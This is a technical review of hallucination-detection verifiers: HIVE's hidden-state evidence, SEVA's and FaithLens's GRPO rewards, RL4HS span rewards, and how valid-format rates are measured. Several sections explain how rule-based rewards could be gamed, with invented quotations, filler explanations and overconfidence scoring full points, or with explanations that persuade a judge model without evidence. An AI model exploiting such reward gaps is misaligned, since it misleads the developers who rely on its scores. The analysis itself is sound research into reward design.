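If a separate head predicts the decision, the decision has its own loss regardless of the record's length, and the system can read it even if the JSON is broken. However, the head may disagree with the decision in the text, so developers need a rule for which one to use.

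The evidence on classification heads is indirect. *Learning Auxiliary Tasks Improves Reference-Free Hallucination Detection in Open-Domain Long-Form Generation* (2025) compares a language model fine-tuned with LoRA to write "True" or "False" with a small separate network that outputs the probability that a claim is factual. The fine-tuned model did better, including on test claims from a different dataset. But fine-tuning also changed the language model's internal features, while training the separate network did not. A head trained together with the language model would have the same advantage, so the result provides little evidence about that design.

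*FaithLens* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports results less favourable to written labels. It compares verifiers that check claims against documents, using average macro-F1 over 12 datasets. FactCG, a classifier with 435 million parameters, scored 78.2%. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which the team fine-tuned on the same 52,000 or so examples to write only a label, scored 79.1%. The Llama model is about 18 times as large, so writing the label as text had no obvious advantage when the output was only a decision.

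### How HIVE adds hidden evidence

HIVE is trained to output ordinary text, but its input also includes the diffusion model's hidden states. Dream produces an answer in 64 denoising steps and LLaDA in 32. At each of the last eight steps, HIVE records the hidden states at the last token of the answer and at up to 16 positions where the token has just changed. A fixed random projection compresses each state to 64 numbers. For each step and layer, HIVE joins the last token's vector and the average of the changed tokens' vectors into one vector of 128 numbers.

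The selector scores each combination from these 128 numbers and learned codes for the step and layer. To train it, Zhao and colleagues merge the 16 highest-scoring candidates and feed the result to another small network, the probe, which predicts whether the answer is hallucinated. A hard choice of 16 candidates has no useful gradient, so the training program makes that choice when it computes the prediction but uses the gradient of the underlying soft scores when it updates the weights. The selector's training uses only the decision label, not the types or rationales.

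The team then freezes the selector and trains the verifier. An encoder converts each of the 16 selected candidates, along with its step, layer and selector weight, into a vector the same size as Qwen's token vectors. The program masks the positions of these vectors in the loss, as it does the prompt. The loss on the JSON tokens trains the encoder and the LoRA matrices together, so the encoder learns to present the hidden states in a form that helps Qwen predict the record.

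### Separating the two gains

HIVE could outperform an untrained verifier because of the fine-tuning, the hidden evidence or both. Zhao and colleagues separate the two on Dream's TriviaQA answers:

| Detector | Input | AUROC | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct without fine-tuning | Text | 76.39% | 73.76% |
| The selector's probe | Hidden states | 84.77% | 80.37% |
| Text-only verifier | Text | 88.54% | 84.25% |
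| HIVE | Text and hidden states | 92.36% | 87.76% |

Fine-tuning on text raised AUROC by 12.15 points, and adding hidden evidence raised it by another 3.82. About three-quarters of the total improvement therefore came from fine-tuning on text, which doesn't require access to the diffusion model.

Some of that larger gain may come from learning HIVE's conventions, such as counting an incomplete answer as hallucinated, which the untrained Qwen model might not do. The fine-tuned verifier may also learn which kinds of question Dream tends to get wrong, and could then make a good guess without knowing the correct answer.

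Hidden evidence improved AUROC in all six settings:

| Diffusion model | Dataset | Text-only verifier | HIVE | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dream | HotpotQA | 89.42% | 91.76% | 2.34 |
| Dream | NQOpenLike | 83.61% | 85.74% | 2.13 |
| Dream | TriviaQA | 88.54% | 92.36% | 3.82 |
| LLaDA | HotpotQA | 89.21% | 90.94% | 1.73 |
| LLaDA | NQOpenLike | 81.11% | 85.71% | 4.60 |
| LLaDA | TriviaQA | 86.40% | 90.66% | 4.26 |

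The average gain is 3.15 points. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the variation between random seeds is unknown. The NQOpenLike results are less certain still, because that test set has only 1,752 answers, of which about 300 are correct. A standard approximation gives each AUROC there a standard error of about one point, so the gain of 2.13 is weak evidence on its own. But all six gains are positive, which would be surprising if hidden evidence made no difference.

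The text-only verifier uses the same base model, decision labels, data splits and training settings as HIVE. But it does not get the list of step-layer pairs, so it cannot learn to copy them, and its training target presumably differs from HIVE's. This difference in targets could account for a small part of HIVE's gain, although removing or replacing the hidden evidence after training also lowers HIVE's performance.

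CCS, a baseline much smaller than the text-only verifier, performed about as well in half of the settings. It is a probe that takes as input the diffusion model's hidden states, averaged over the answer. On Dream's TriviaQA answers, its AUROC was 88.75%, compared with 88.54% for the text-only verifier. A developer who has access to the diffusion model and needs only a score might reasonably start with such a probe, since HIVE's additional accuracy requires a 7-billion-parameter verifier.

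### New datasets

Zhao and colleagues also took the two verifiers they had trained on Dream's TriviaQA answers and tested them on the other datasets without any adjustment:

| Test set | Text-only, trained on TriviaQA | HIVE, trained on TriviaQA | Text-only, trained on the test set's own dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 82.47% | 85.32% | 89.42% |
| NQOpenLike | 75.68% | 80.78% | 83.61% |

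HIVE kept its lead, which grew to 5.10 points on NQOpenLike. This suggests that some signals in Dream's hidden states are not specific to one collection of questions.

But training on answers from the same dataset as the test mattered more than hidden-state evidence. A text-only verifier trained on 6,130 NQOpenLike answers did better on that dataset than HIVE did after training on 48,902 TriviaQA answers. For a developer with a new set of questions, labelling a few thousand answers may be a better use of effort than recording hidden states.

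The experiment changed only the dataset, and all three datasets consist of short factual questions. Transfer to another diffusion model would be harder, because hidden states in one model do not correspond in a fixed way to those in another. HIVE would probably need a new selector and encoder for each model it checks.

### The cost of a complete record

Zhao and colleagues timed the system on 100 TriviaQA answers, one at a time, on an Nvidia H100 graphics processor. Dream took 1,284 milliseconds to generate an answer by itself. Generating and checking an answer took 2,465 milliseconds with the text-only verifier and 3,241 with HIVE, which is 31% longer. Peak memory rose from 42.6 to 47.5 gigabytes.

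Finding the evidence takes little of this time. Recording the hidden states takes 126 milliseconds and running the selector takes 8, while the verifier takes 1,730. The verifier writes one token at a time, and about two-thirds of its output is a list of pairs that the pipeline already has. Leaving out the pairs would probably save a large part of the verifier's time. A system that needs only the hallucination score could stop the verifier as soon as it reaches the decision.

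### Whether the extra fields help the decision

HIVE's experiments do not show whether training on the type, pairs and rationale makes the decision better or worse. The natural test is to train another verifier on the same inputs with only the decision as the target, but Zhao and colleagues do not report one. Their "binary decision only" ablation still uses the ordinary HIVE verifier and only replaces its continuous score with the 0 or 1 in the record.

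Because HIVE writes the decision first, any effect of the extra fields on it has to come through training.

The FaithRS detector is the closest comparison, because its record also seems to start with the decision. Liu, Zhang and colleagues compared a baseline with seven settings in the detector's reinforcement training, each involving one or more of the explanatory fields (causes, evidence and justification). All seven had lower accuracy and F1 than the baseline. The baseline reached 88.7% accuracy and 90.1% F1, compared with 85.4% and 87.0% for the setting with all three fields.

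This is some evidence that explanatory fields can harm the decision, but it is not strong. The team gives no confidence intervals and does not specify whether the baseline detector omits the fields from its output or only from this stage of training. Even the baseline had already learned to write explanations, because the detector trained on full records during SFT.

FaithLens points the other way, at least when the text comes before the label. Si and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on several kinds of target and measured the average macro-F1 on the same 12 datasets, before any reinforcement learning:

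| Target | Training examples | Average macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Label only | About 52,000 | 79.1% |
| Explanation, then label | About 12,000 | 75.8% |
| Reasoning, then label | About 12,000 | 81.2% |
| Reasoning, explanation, then label | About 12,000 | 82.6% |

The explanation is a short justification for the user, while the reasoning is a longer analysis by the model that generated the training data. Reasoning seems to help. The explanation added 1.4 points when it followed the reasoning, but training on only the explanation and label did worse than training on the label alone. This may be because a short explanation forces the model to commit to an answer before it has done much analysis.

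The label-only model had more than four times as much data, but that data had not been filtered for quality. Without a label-only model trained on the smaller filtered set, the comparison cannot separate the effect of the added text from the effect of the filtering. HIVE's short template rationale also resembles the explanations more than the reasoning, and it comes after the decision.

ClearCheck, another verifier in the FaithLens comparison, was trained on both direct answers and answers with reasoning. According to Si and colleagues, its developers found no difference in results between the two. But the same model produced both kinds of answer, so learning to reason may have improved its direct answers too.

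*Reasoning's Razor* (2025) reports that reasoning improves accuracy in hallucination detection but can reduce recall at the decision thresholds that matter most in use. Average scores can miss this loss of recall, so a comparison of targets should measure recall at a fixed rate of false alarms, as well as AUROC or F1.

For HIVE, such a comparison could keep the 16 evidence vectors and the training data fixed and use four targets: the decision alone, the decision with the type, the decision with the rationale, and the full record. Each target would need several random seeds, because the differences might be only a point or two. Training one verifier takes 20 to 90 hours on a single H100, so four targets with three seeds each would take 240 to 1,080 hours. That is close to the 420 to 1,140 hours Zhao and colleagues estimate for all their main experiments.

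## Reinforcement learning with a reward for each field

Supervised fine-tuning teaches a verifier to copy one target record for each input. But a claim can have several good alignments and many acceptable explanations, and the loss penalises any wording that differs from the target. In reinforcement learning, the verifier writes its own records, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. SEVA, FaithLens and the hallucinated-span detector RL4HS all use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), but they reward different things.

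### How GRPO compares outputs

For each prompt, GRPO samples a group of outputs from the current model and gives each one a reward r. It then converts the rewards into advantages:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / (σ + ε)

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The update makes an output's tokens more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if the advantage is negative.

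In an example from Yuan and colleagues, eight outputs for the same prompt have rewards of 1.13, 0.95, 0.71, 0.63, 0.42, 0.28, 0.15 and 0. The mean is 0.53 and the standard deviation is 0.39, so the best output has an advantage of about +1.5 and the worst about −1.4. If all eight rewards were equal, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from that prompt.

Two other parts of the algorithm keep the updates small. The first clips the ratio of an output's probability under the updated model to its probability under the model that generated it (FaithLens keeps this ratio between 0.8 and 1.2). The second is a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from the model that training started from.

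SEVA scores each field separately but adds the scores together before computing the advantage, so every token in a record gets the same advantage. A record with excellent alignments and a wrong label may get a positive advantage, which reinforces the wrong label too. These effects should average out over many samples, but the algorithm gets no direct signal about which field the points came from.

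Yuan and colleagues start from the 3-billion-parameter verifier that they fine-tuned on the teacher's records. They use 4,500 ANLI prompts and sample eight outputs for each at a temperature of 1.2, which makes the outputs more varied. With 64 prompts per step, five passes through the data take about 350 steps and 16 GPU-hours. They set β to 0.001 because 0.01 kept the model too close to its starting point and 0 let it exploit the format score.

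### SEVA's reward

The total reward is a weighted sum of five scores plus a term for confidence:

R = 0.10 R_format + 0.30 R_alignment + 0.30 R_chain + 0.15 R_label + 0.15 R_diagnosis + R_confidence

A program computes each part with simple rules:

| Part | Rule |
|---|---|
| Format | 0, 0.2, 0.5 or 1, depending on how complete the JSON is |
| Alignment | Average over entries: 0.3 for a claim span, 0.3 for a source span or "not found", 0.2 for an allowed status, 0.1 for a claim span of 3–200 characters, 0.1 for a source span of 3–500 characters |
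| Reasoning chain | Average over steps: 0.3 for an allowed judgement, 0.3 for an explanation of at least 10 characters, 0.2 for at least 5 characters of source text, 0.2 for naming a part of the claim. A bonus of up to 0.2 for three or more steps |
| Label | 1 if it matches the reference, otherwise 0 |
| Diagnosis, if the reference is Not Attributable | 0.6 for an error type from the list, 0.4 for a fix of at least 10 characters |
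| Diagnosis, if the reference is Attributable | 1 if the record reports no error, 0.3 if it reports one |
| Confidence | +0.15 × confidence if the label is right, −0.10 × confidence if it is wrong |

The paper gives the lengths without a unit, but characters seem most likely. An output that is not JSON gets a total of 0.

Yuan and colleagues say that each of the five scores lies between 0 and 1, so the bonus for longer chains can only make up for incomplete steps, and the highest possible total is 1.15. They give a maximum of 1.28, which these rules cannot reach even if the bonus could raise the chain score above 1.

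### Scoring two outputs by hand

In one test example, the claim is that a study involved 500 participants from 12 countries, but the source mentions 500 volunteers from 8 different nations. SEVA correctly pairs "12 countries" with "8 different nations" as a mismatch, labels the claim Not Attributable with the type numerical exaggeration, and proposes "Change 12 to 8." Suppose it also fills in both reasoning steps completely and gives a confidence of 0.9.

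Another output might contain only the label Attributable and a confidence of 0.7. SEVA sometimes wrote records like this before reinforcement learning.

| Part | Complete and right | Bare and wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Format | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Alignment | 0.30 | 0 |
| Reasoning chain | 0.30 | 0 |
| Label | 0.15 | 0 |
| Diagnosis | 0.15 | 0 |
| Confidence | +0.135 | −0.07 |
| **Total** | **1.135** | **−0.02** |

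The 0.05 is based on the assumption that a record with two of the four required fields earns a format score of 0.5. The bare record still does slightly worse than an output that is not JSON.

A complete record with the wrong label would score 0.61 at a confidence of 0.9, while a bare record with the right label would score only about 0.31 at a confidence of 0.7. Yuan and colleagues want this ranking because they think a reward for the label alone "pays for lucky guesses", while theirs rewards real verification. The rules can't distinguish real verification from text that merely fills the fields, which weakens this argument.

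### What the reward does not check

None of the rules compares a quoted span with the claim or the source, so even an invented quotation gets the points if its length is acceptable. The status "match" gets the same 0.2 as "mismatch", whichever is right. An explanation gets its points if it has at least 10 characters, regardless of what it says.

The diagnosis has the same weakness. In the example about the study, "temporal shift" would earn as much as "numerical exaggeration" because both error types are on the list, and "Delete the claim" would earn as much as the correct fix. A record with invented quotations, the wrong error type and a useless fix would therefore also score 1.135 if its label and confidence were the same.

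The reward also does not require the record to cover the whole claim. The alignment score is an average, so one complete entry gets the same score as five. One complete reasoning step also gets the full chain score if the program caps that score at 1.

SEVA probably does not write records as empty as these, because it starts from a model that learned to imitate GPT-4o-mini's records, and the penalty for drifting discourages large changes. But the reward does not increase when the model quotes more accurately or chooses better error types. Only the label score and the rules that use the reference label to score the diagnosis and confidence depend on a correct judgement.

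Some of these gaps would be easy to close. A program can search the claim and source for each quoted span and give no points for a span that is missing. Checking the error type is harder, because ANLI has no reference types. The altered claims from SEVA's later rounds have an intended error type, which a reward could use.

### Results on ClearFacts

Reinforcement learning raised the 3-billion-parameter verifier's macro-F1 on ClearFacts from 64.9% to 69.0%. Yuan and colleagues resampled the test claims to estimate a 95% confidence interval of 1.95 to 6.21 points for the gain, so it is unlikely to be due to the particular claims in the benchmark. The interval does not cover variation between training runs, and they report only one run.

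The alignment score rose from 0.917 to 0.997 and the chain score from 0.917 to 0.995, while the share of outputs that passed SEVA's format check rose from 72% to 100%. The reward itself uses the alignment and chain scores. Their rise shows that the model learned to fill in the fields, but it is weak evidence that the contents are right.

The team also trained a verifier with a binary reward, which gives 1 for a right label and 0 for a wrong label or an output that fails to parse. The other settings were the same. Its F1 stayed below 65%, so it did no better than the model it started from. They then varied the balance between the process scores (format, alignment and chain) and the outcome scores (label and diagnosis):

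| Process/outcome weights | ClearFacts F1 | Alignment score | Passed format check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90/10 | 67.2% | 0.998 | 100% |
| 70/30 | 69.0% | 0.997 | 100% |
| 50/50 | 68.1% | 0.985 | 98% |
| 30/70 | 66.8% | 0.945 | 85% |
| 0/100 (binary reward) | below 65% | below 0.92 | about 72% |

The first four settings all beat supervised fine-tuning, but the differences between them are small. A second training run could easily reverse the 0.9-point gap between 70/30 and 50/50. The last row changes the weights and also uses a binary reward, which removes the partial credit for the diagnosis that outcome scores alone would still include.

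A larger model brought a similar improvement without reinforcement learning. A 7-billion-parameter version trained only with supervised fine-tuning reached 68.5%. GPT-4o-mini, the teacher, scored 69.8% in the same format.

Verifiers that return only a label did much better. MiniCheck-7B scored 81.2% and ClearCheck-8B about 84%. Both are larger than SEVA-3B and were trained on different data. According to Si and colleagues, MiniCheck-7B used 35,000 synthetic examples, while ClearCheck used 57,000 ANLI examples and about 25,000 synthetic examples that require multi-step reasoning. Yuan and colleagues attribute the gap to the amount of data, since SEVA had only about 5,000 structured records. That is plausible, but they did not train a label-only verifier on SEVA's data or SEVA on the larger sets, so the effect of the structured format on these scores is unknown.

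### Mixed results on other benchmarks

The same verifier improved on two of the other three benchmarks:

| Verifier | FEVER | TruthfulQA | HaluEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 91.0% | 48.6% | 34.0% |
| SEVA-3B after supervised fine-tuning | 76.3% | 72.1% | 42.0% |
| SEVA-3B after GRPO | 84.9% | 82.7% | 39.4% |

The gains on FEVER (8.6 points) and TruthfulQA (10.6 points) are large, even for samples of 200 and 400 claims. Yuan and colleagues attribute SEVA's lead over GPT-4o-mini on TruthfulQA to the reward for citing the source in every step. But SEVA was already 23.5 points ahead before reinforcement learning, so most of the lead must have another cause.

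The loss of 2.6 points on HaluEval is not statistically significant, and the HaluEval scores are suspiciously low. Half of the 200 claims are attributable, so random guessing would give a macro-F1 of about 50%. After GRPO, SEVA labelled 55.5% of the claims Not Attributable, and with that share its macro-F1 of 39.4% implies an accuracy of about 40%. Since this is worse than chance, SEVA's interpretation of the claims and sources may differ from that of the people who defined the labels, and the scores are a poor basis for judging the reward.

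Yuan and colleagues then ran four rounds of self-training on a 7-billion-parameter version. The first round only added rules to the prompt, and the other three trained the model with altered claims that targeted its weakest error types. Over the four rounds, F1 rose by 14.9 points on HaluEval, fell by 12.4 on TruthfulQA, and changed little on ClearFacts and FEVER. The loss mostly cancelled the gain, so the average over the four benchmarks rose by only 0.9 points. The paper describes the starting model as a GRPO checkpoint but also states that the team applied GRPO only to the 3-billion-parameter version, so it is unclear whether the reward contributed to these results.

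### Does a binary reward remove the gradient?

Yuan and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation for the failure of the binary reward. They estimate that 37% of the fine-tuned model's outputs receive a reward of 1. They argue that because most outputs receive 0, the rewards in a group are nearly uniform, so the advantages shrink towards zero and the gradient vanishes. They call this advantage collapse and expect it in any task where an output has several required parts.

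Their own success rate does not support this. If the eight outputs in a group are independent, the probability that all of them get the same reward is:

0.37⁸ + 0.63⁸ ≈ 0.0004 + 0.0248 ≈ 2.5%

The other 97.5% of groups contain both 0s and 1s. The standard deviation of the reward is √(0.37 × 0.63), or about 0.48, so a typical success has an advantage of 0.63 / 0.48 ≈ +1.3 and a typical failure has −0.37 / 0.48 ≈ −0.8. In the training log, however, the maximum advantage is only +0.12 and the minimum −0.15 at the start, and these shrink to +0.04 and −0.05 by step 350.

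The argument leaves out the division by σ. When successes are rare, σ is small, so dividing by it increases the advantage of each success. A single success among eight outputs has an advantage of about +2.5. The paper illustrates collapse with a group of two 1s and six 0s and reports advantages of about ±0.04, but the published formula gives +1.6 for each 1 and −0.5 for each 0.

Any group of eight that contains both rewards has at least one advantage of 0.93 or more in absolute value. If every group were uniform, all the advantages would be zero. The logged extremes fit neither case, so the team may have logged a different quantity, such as an average, or the code may differ from the formula.

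Collapse is still possible if the success rate is close to 0 or 1 on individual prompts. For example, a model with an overall success rate of 37% could always succeed on 37% of prompts and always fail on the rest, so every group would be uniform.

But the reported format failures make such an extreme split unlikely. Suppose the model always chooses the same label for a given prompt, this label is right for 65% of prompts, and each output independently has a 28% chance of failing to parse. About 93% of groups for the correctly labelled prompts would contain at least one failure and one success, so about 60% of all groups would be mixed. Format failures may cluster on difficult prompts, which would lower this figure. However, Yuan and colleagues rely on the same failures to argue that rewards under their own scheme always vary within a group.

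Other parts of the log conflict with their account. They conclude that the model "never updates" under the binary reward, but the entropy of its outputs, a measure of how varied they are, fell from 0.20 to 0.14. This suggests that training did change the model. Under SEVA's own reward, the logged average starts at 1.01, but it could not exceed about 0.8 if 28% of outputs scored 0 and 35% of the others had the wrong label.

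SEVA's main run gives another reason for doubt. The format and alignment scores were close to their maximum by step 150, so they could hardly vary within a group after that. Most of the remaining variation must have come from the label, diagnosis and confidence scores, which depend largely on whether the label is right. By then the reward had become nearly binary, but F1 kept rising until step 350.

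The binary reward still did worse than the detailed reward with otherwise identical settings. It may have been too crude early in training, because it gave 0 both to an output with a misplaced bracket and to a well-formed output with the wrong label. The detailed reward could distinguish the two, which may have helped the model fix its format first and its labels later. Starting a binary run from the checkpoint at step 150 would test this explanation. The existing evidence is a single binary run, for which the paper gives only upper bounds and approximate figures.

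### Why the reward favours false alarms

The diagnosis score makes the penalty for missing an unsupported claim larger than the penalty for a false alarm. If SEVA misses an unsupported claim and reports no error, it loses 0.15 for the label and 0.15 for the diagnosis, a total of 0.30. If it raises a false alarm, it loses 0.15 for the label but only 0.105 for the diagnosis, a total of 0.255, because an unnecessary error report still receives 30% of the diagnosis score.

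Let p be the probability that a claim is unsupported. Flagging it gives the higher expected reward if:

0.30p > 0.255(1 − p)

The reward favours an alarm only when p is above about 46%. If the model gives a confidence of 0.9 either way, the confidence term adds 0.225 to both losses and the threshold rises to about 48%.

After GRPO, SEVA wrongly flagged 35.9% of the supported claims in ClearFacts, up from 31.8%, and missed 25.4% of the unsupported claims, down from 38.5%. Yuan and colleagues blame the diagnosis score for the false alarms and suggest normalising the reward separately for each label, though they have not tested this. In an appendix they also blame the confidence term, but that term treats both labels alike.

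The diagnosis score's effect is in the same direction as the change, but it is probably too weak to explain all of it. GRPO also removes much of the difference in reward between misses and false alarms. All outputs in a group share one reference label, so a group can contain misses or false alarms but never both. If its outputs differ only in the label and diagnosis, dividing by σ gives the same advantages whether a mistake lowers the reward by 0.30 or 0.255. The difference affects the advantages only when other parts of the reward also vary, and those had almost stopped varying by the middle of training. The mismatch between ANLI and ClearFacts is another possible cause. A run that gave no diagnosis points for false alarms would make both mistakes lower the reward by 0.30 and show how much this rule matters.

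### Why the confidence term does not teach calibration

A verifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 70% of the labels with a confidence of 0.7 are correct. SEVA's confidence term does not encourage this. If the label has a probability q of being right and the model states a confidence c, the expected payment is:

0.15cq − 0.10c(1 − q) = c(0.25q − 0.10)

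When q is above 0.4, the expression in brackets is positive and the best choice is c = 1. When q is below 0.4, it is c = 0. No value of q makes 0.7 the best answer. Since there are only two labels, the more likely one has a probability of at least 0.5, so a model that chooses it should always report complete confidence.

Yuan and colleagues weight confidence at 0.15 when the answer is right and 0.10 when it is wrong. This contradicts their reason for making the weights unequal, which is that a confident mistake does more harm than a confident correct answer does good. They call SEVA's confidence "calibrated" but report no measurement of calibration.

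In theory, a quadratic score such as 1 − (c − y)², where y is 1 for a right label and 0 for a wrong one, would solve the problem, because its expected value is highest when the stated confidence c equals q, the probability that the label is right. GRPO's normalisation could distort this incentive, so developers would still have to measure calibration after training.

### Rewarding an explanation that another model can use

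After supervised fine-tuning, Si and colleagues train FaithLens with GRPO on 16,714 further examples, with seven outputs per group. The reward is the sum of three scores, each 0 or 1. One is for the right label and one for the required format. For the third, an untrained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which the team calls the novice, reads the document, the claim and FaithLens's explanation. The explanation earns a point, whatever its length, if the novice then chooses the right label.

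The team measured the average macro-F1 on 12 datasets. They also asked GPT-4.1 to rate the explanations of correctly judged claims for readability, helpfulness and informativeness:

| Training | Average macro-F1 | Explanation rating |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 82.6% | 83.8% |
| Then GRPO without the explanation score | 85.7% | 84.7% |
| Then GRPO with all three scores | 86.4% | 90.4% |
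| GRPO with all three scores, but no fine-tuning first | 83.4% | 88.1% |

Most of the improvement in F1 came from rewarding the label and format. Adding the explanation score to the reward raised F1 by only 0.7 points, but it raised the rating of the explanations by 5.7. Rewarding a field can therefore improve that field considerably with little effect on the decision.

The second row also weakens the theory of advantage collapse. FaithLens must write reasoning, an explanation and a label, yet a reward made of only two yes-or-no scores still raised its F1 by 3.1 points. Binary rewards therefore do not always fail on structured output, though this does not prove that SEVA's binary run should have worked, because FaithLens started from a stronger model.

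When Si and colleagues replaced the novice, Llama, with the much stronger DeepSeek-V3.2-Think, the explanation rating fell to 86.5%. They suspect that the stronger model can find the right label even when the explanation is bad, so bad explanations are rewarded too.

The model could exploit this reward too, because an explanation that states the right verdict without citing any evidence might still persuade the novice. The reward also overlaps with the one for the label, because an explanation that supports the wrong label will usually mislead the novice. Some of the extra 0.7 points may therefore come from giving correct labels more weight.

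The team also trained a version on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, SEVA-3B's base model. This version averaged 83.4% on the 12 datasets, where MiniCheck averaged 80.7% and ClearCheck 80.1%, close to their ClearFacts scores. The 83.4% is not directly comparable with SEVA's 69.0% because the benchmarks differ. But it suggests a small verifier can explain its decisions without falling far behind verifiers that only return a label.

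### Rewarding spans that match a reference

A reward can check evidence directly if the training data mark the hallucinated words. *Learning to Reason for Hallucination Span Detection* (Su, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses RAGTruth, a dataset of summaries, answers to questions and descriptions of structured data in which people marked the unsupported passages. The paper's verifier, RL4HS, writes out its reasoning and then a JSON list of hallucinated spans.

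If the text has no hallucinations and the list is empty, the reward is 1. Otherwise it is the F1 score for overlapping characters:

F1 = 2 × (characters in both) / (characters predicted + characters marked)

In one example, an article about a restaurant mentions "takeout options, and catering services", but the data do not list catering. Suppose the marked span is "catering services", which has 17 characters. A verifier that returns exactly those words earns a reward of 1. If it returns the whole phrase of 38 characters, it earns 34/55, or about 0.62. An invented quotation earns nothing, because the program cannot find it in the article.

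This reward also produced a bias, but in the opposite direction from SEVA's. The model can easily earn the full reward on a clean text by returning an empty list, but on a hallucinated text it has to report the exact words. Su and colleagues found that GRPO gave empty lists higher advantages on average, and the model became less likely to report spans.

Lowering the reward for a correct empty list does not help. On a clean text, every output earns either the full reward or nothing. Halving the reward halves both the distance from the mean and the standard deviation, so the advantages stay the same. The team instead multiplies the advantages by 0.5 after normalisation for texts without hallucinations, a method they call class-aware policy optimization (CAPO). With a 7-billion-parameter model, the average results on the three tasks were:

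| Training | Span F1 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 50.1% | 54.1% | 47.0% |
| GRPO | 54.2% | 64.9% | 47.3% |
| CAPO | 55.9% | 62.9% | 51.2% |

CAPO recovered some recall but lost a little precision. Its advantage over GRPO came mainly from the descriptions of structured data, where F1 rose from 56.3% to 60.4%. Its F1 was slightly lower on summaries, and the difference on question answering was smaller than the variation between results.

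The model trained with reinforcement learning reasoned before returning its spans, but the supervised fine-tuned model did not. Some of the 5.8-point gain over supervised fine-tuning may therefore come from the reasoning rather than the reward.

Reinforcement learning made the models better at locating hallucinations, but Su and colleagues found almost no change in how well they decided whether a text contained any. At 7 billion parameters, the F1 for this decision was 77.1% after supervised fine-tuning and 77.1% after reinforcement learning. At 14 billion, it was 77.9% and 78.0%.

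## How the valid-format rate is measured

The valid-format rate is the share of a verifier's outputs that pass a format check:

valid-format rate = outputs that pass / all outputs

The valid-format rate depends heavily on the check used to measure it. One program may accept any text that contains a JSON object, while another accepts only complete and consistent records. Names such as "valid JSON" and "format compliance" do not specify which check a developer used.

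### Five checks of rising strictness

| Check | What an output needs to pass |
|---|---|
| Object found | The text contains a JSON object somewhere |
| Whole output | The text is one JSON object and nothing else |
| Fields present | The object has every required field |
| Values allowed | Every value has the right data type and comes from the permitted list or range |
| Fields agree | The values fit together, so an answer judged correct has the type "none" |

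The table shows the results of each check on five invented outputs. The example schema requires a decision, a hallucination type and a rationale. The decision uses HIVE's codes, 0 for hallucinated and 1 for correct. An output that fails one check also fails all the stricter ones.

| Output | Object found | Whole output | Fields present | Values allowed | Fields agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `{"decision": 0, "hallucination_type": "factual_error", "rationale": "Wrong person."}` | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
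| `{"decision": 1, "hallucination_type": "factual_error", "rationale": "Wrong person."}` | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| `{"decision": 0, "hallucination_type": "wrong_name", "rationale": "Wrong person."}` | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| `{"decision": 0, "rationale": "Wrong person."}` | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| `My judgement: {"decision": 0, "hallucination_type": "factual_error", "rationale": "Wrong person."}` | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
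| **Valid-format rate** | **100%** | **80%** | **60%** | **40%** | **20%** |

The same five outputs therefore have a rate of anywhere from 20% to 100%.

The last output contains a good record after two introductory words. A developer could extract the object before checking its fields, which would raise the rates for the three strictest checks to 80%, 60% and 40%. For some models, this choice can decide the whole result. In *Leveraging Large Language Models to Extract and Translate Medical Information* (2026), which tests models on doctors' notes, a very common error was a formatting tag around the JSON. The DeepSeek and Phi models consistently added the tag, while Mistral always returned the JSON alone. A "whole output" check would fail nearly everything from DeepSeek and Phi, even if the records inside the tags were flawless.

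Data types cause less obvious problems. A strict validator rejects `"decision": "0"` if the schema requires a number, but a lenient program may convert the text to a number and accept it. If the program accepts the text without converting it, carelessly written code could read a hallucinated answer as correct, because Python treats the text "0" as true.

### HIVE's rates and their uncertainty

Zhao and colleagues extract the first valid JSON object from each output, so their "valid-JSON rate" uses the "object found" check, and text around the object doesn't affect it. They report a rate of 100.00% in four of the six settings, 99.83% for Dream's NQOpenLike answers and 99.43% for LLaDA's.

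The sizes of the test sets make it possible to recover the number of failures:

| Setting | Outputs | Valid-JSON rate | Failures | 95% interval for the failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, each diffusion model | 17,794 | 100.00% | 0 | 0 to 0.021% |
| TriviaQA, each diffusion model | 13,973 | 100.00% | 0 | 0 to 0.026% |
| NQOpenLike, Dream | 1,752 | 99.83% | 3 | 0.04% to 0.50% |
| NQOpenLike, LLaDA | 1,752 | 99.43% | 10 | 0.27% to 1.05% |

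A single failure in either of the larger test sets would have lowered the rate to 99.99%, so 100.00% means zero failures there. Rounding to one decimal place can hide a failure. *The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) tested three small models with software that enforces a schema and reported 100.0% validity over 3,000 outputs, but its breakdown by task gives 99.8% for one group of 600, so at least one output failed.

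Zero observed failures do not mean that the true failure rate is zero. If each output fails independently with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n outputs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper end of an exact 95% interval is the value of p that makes this chance 2.5%:

p = 1 − 0.025^(1/n) ≈ 3.7/n

With 100 outputs and no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3.6%. With HIVE's 17,794 HotpotQA outputs, it is unlikely to exceed 0.021%. Bootstrapping, which estimates an interval by drawing new samples from the existing results, doesn't work when there are no failures, because every new sample also has a valid-format rate of 100%.

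The two NQOpenLike verifiers had 3 and 10 failures, a difference that could be due to chance. If they were equally reliable, they would split 13 failures at least this unevenly about 9% of the time. The difference between NQOpenLike and the other datasets is much clearer, since the other four settings produced no failures in 63,534 outputs. The intervals cover only the sampling of test questions, not variation between training runs, so a second run might produce a verifier with a different failure rate.

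These figures are strong evidence that HIVE's verifier almost always writes a readable JSON object, but weaker evidence that the object is a proper judgement. Zhao and colleagues say their evaluation checks whether the type is consistent with the decision, but they do not report how often it is, nor do they give a separate rate for missing fields or disallowed values.

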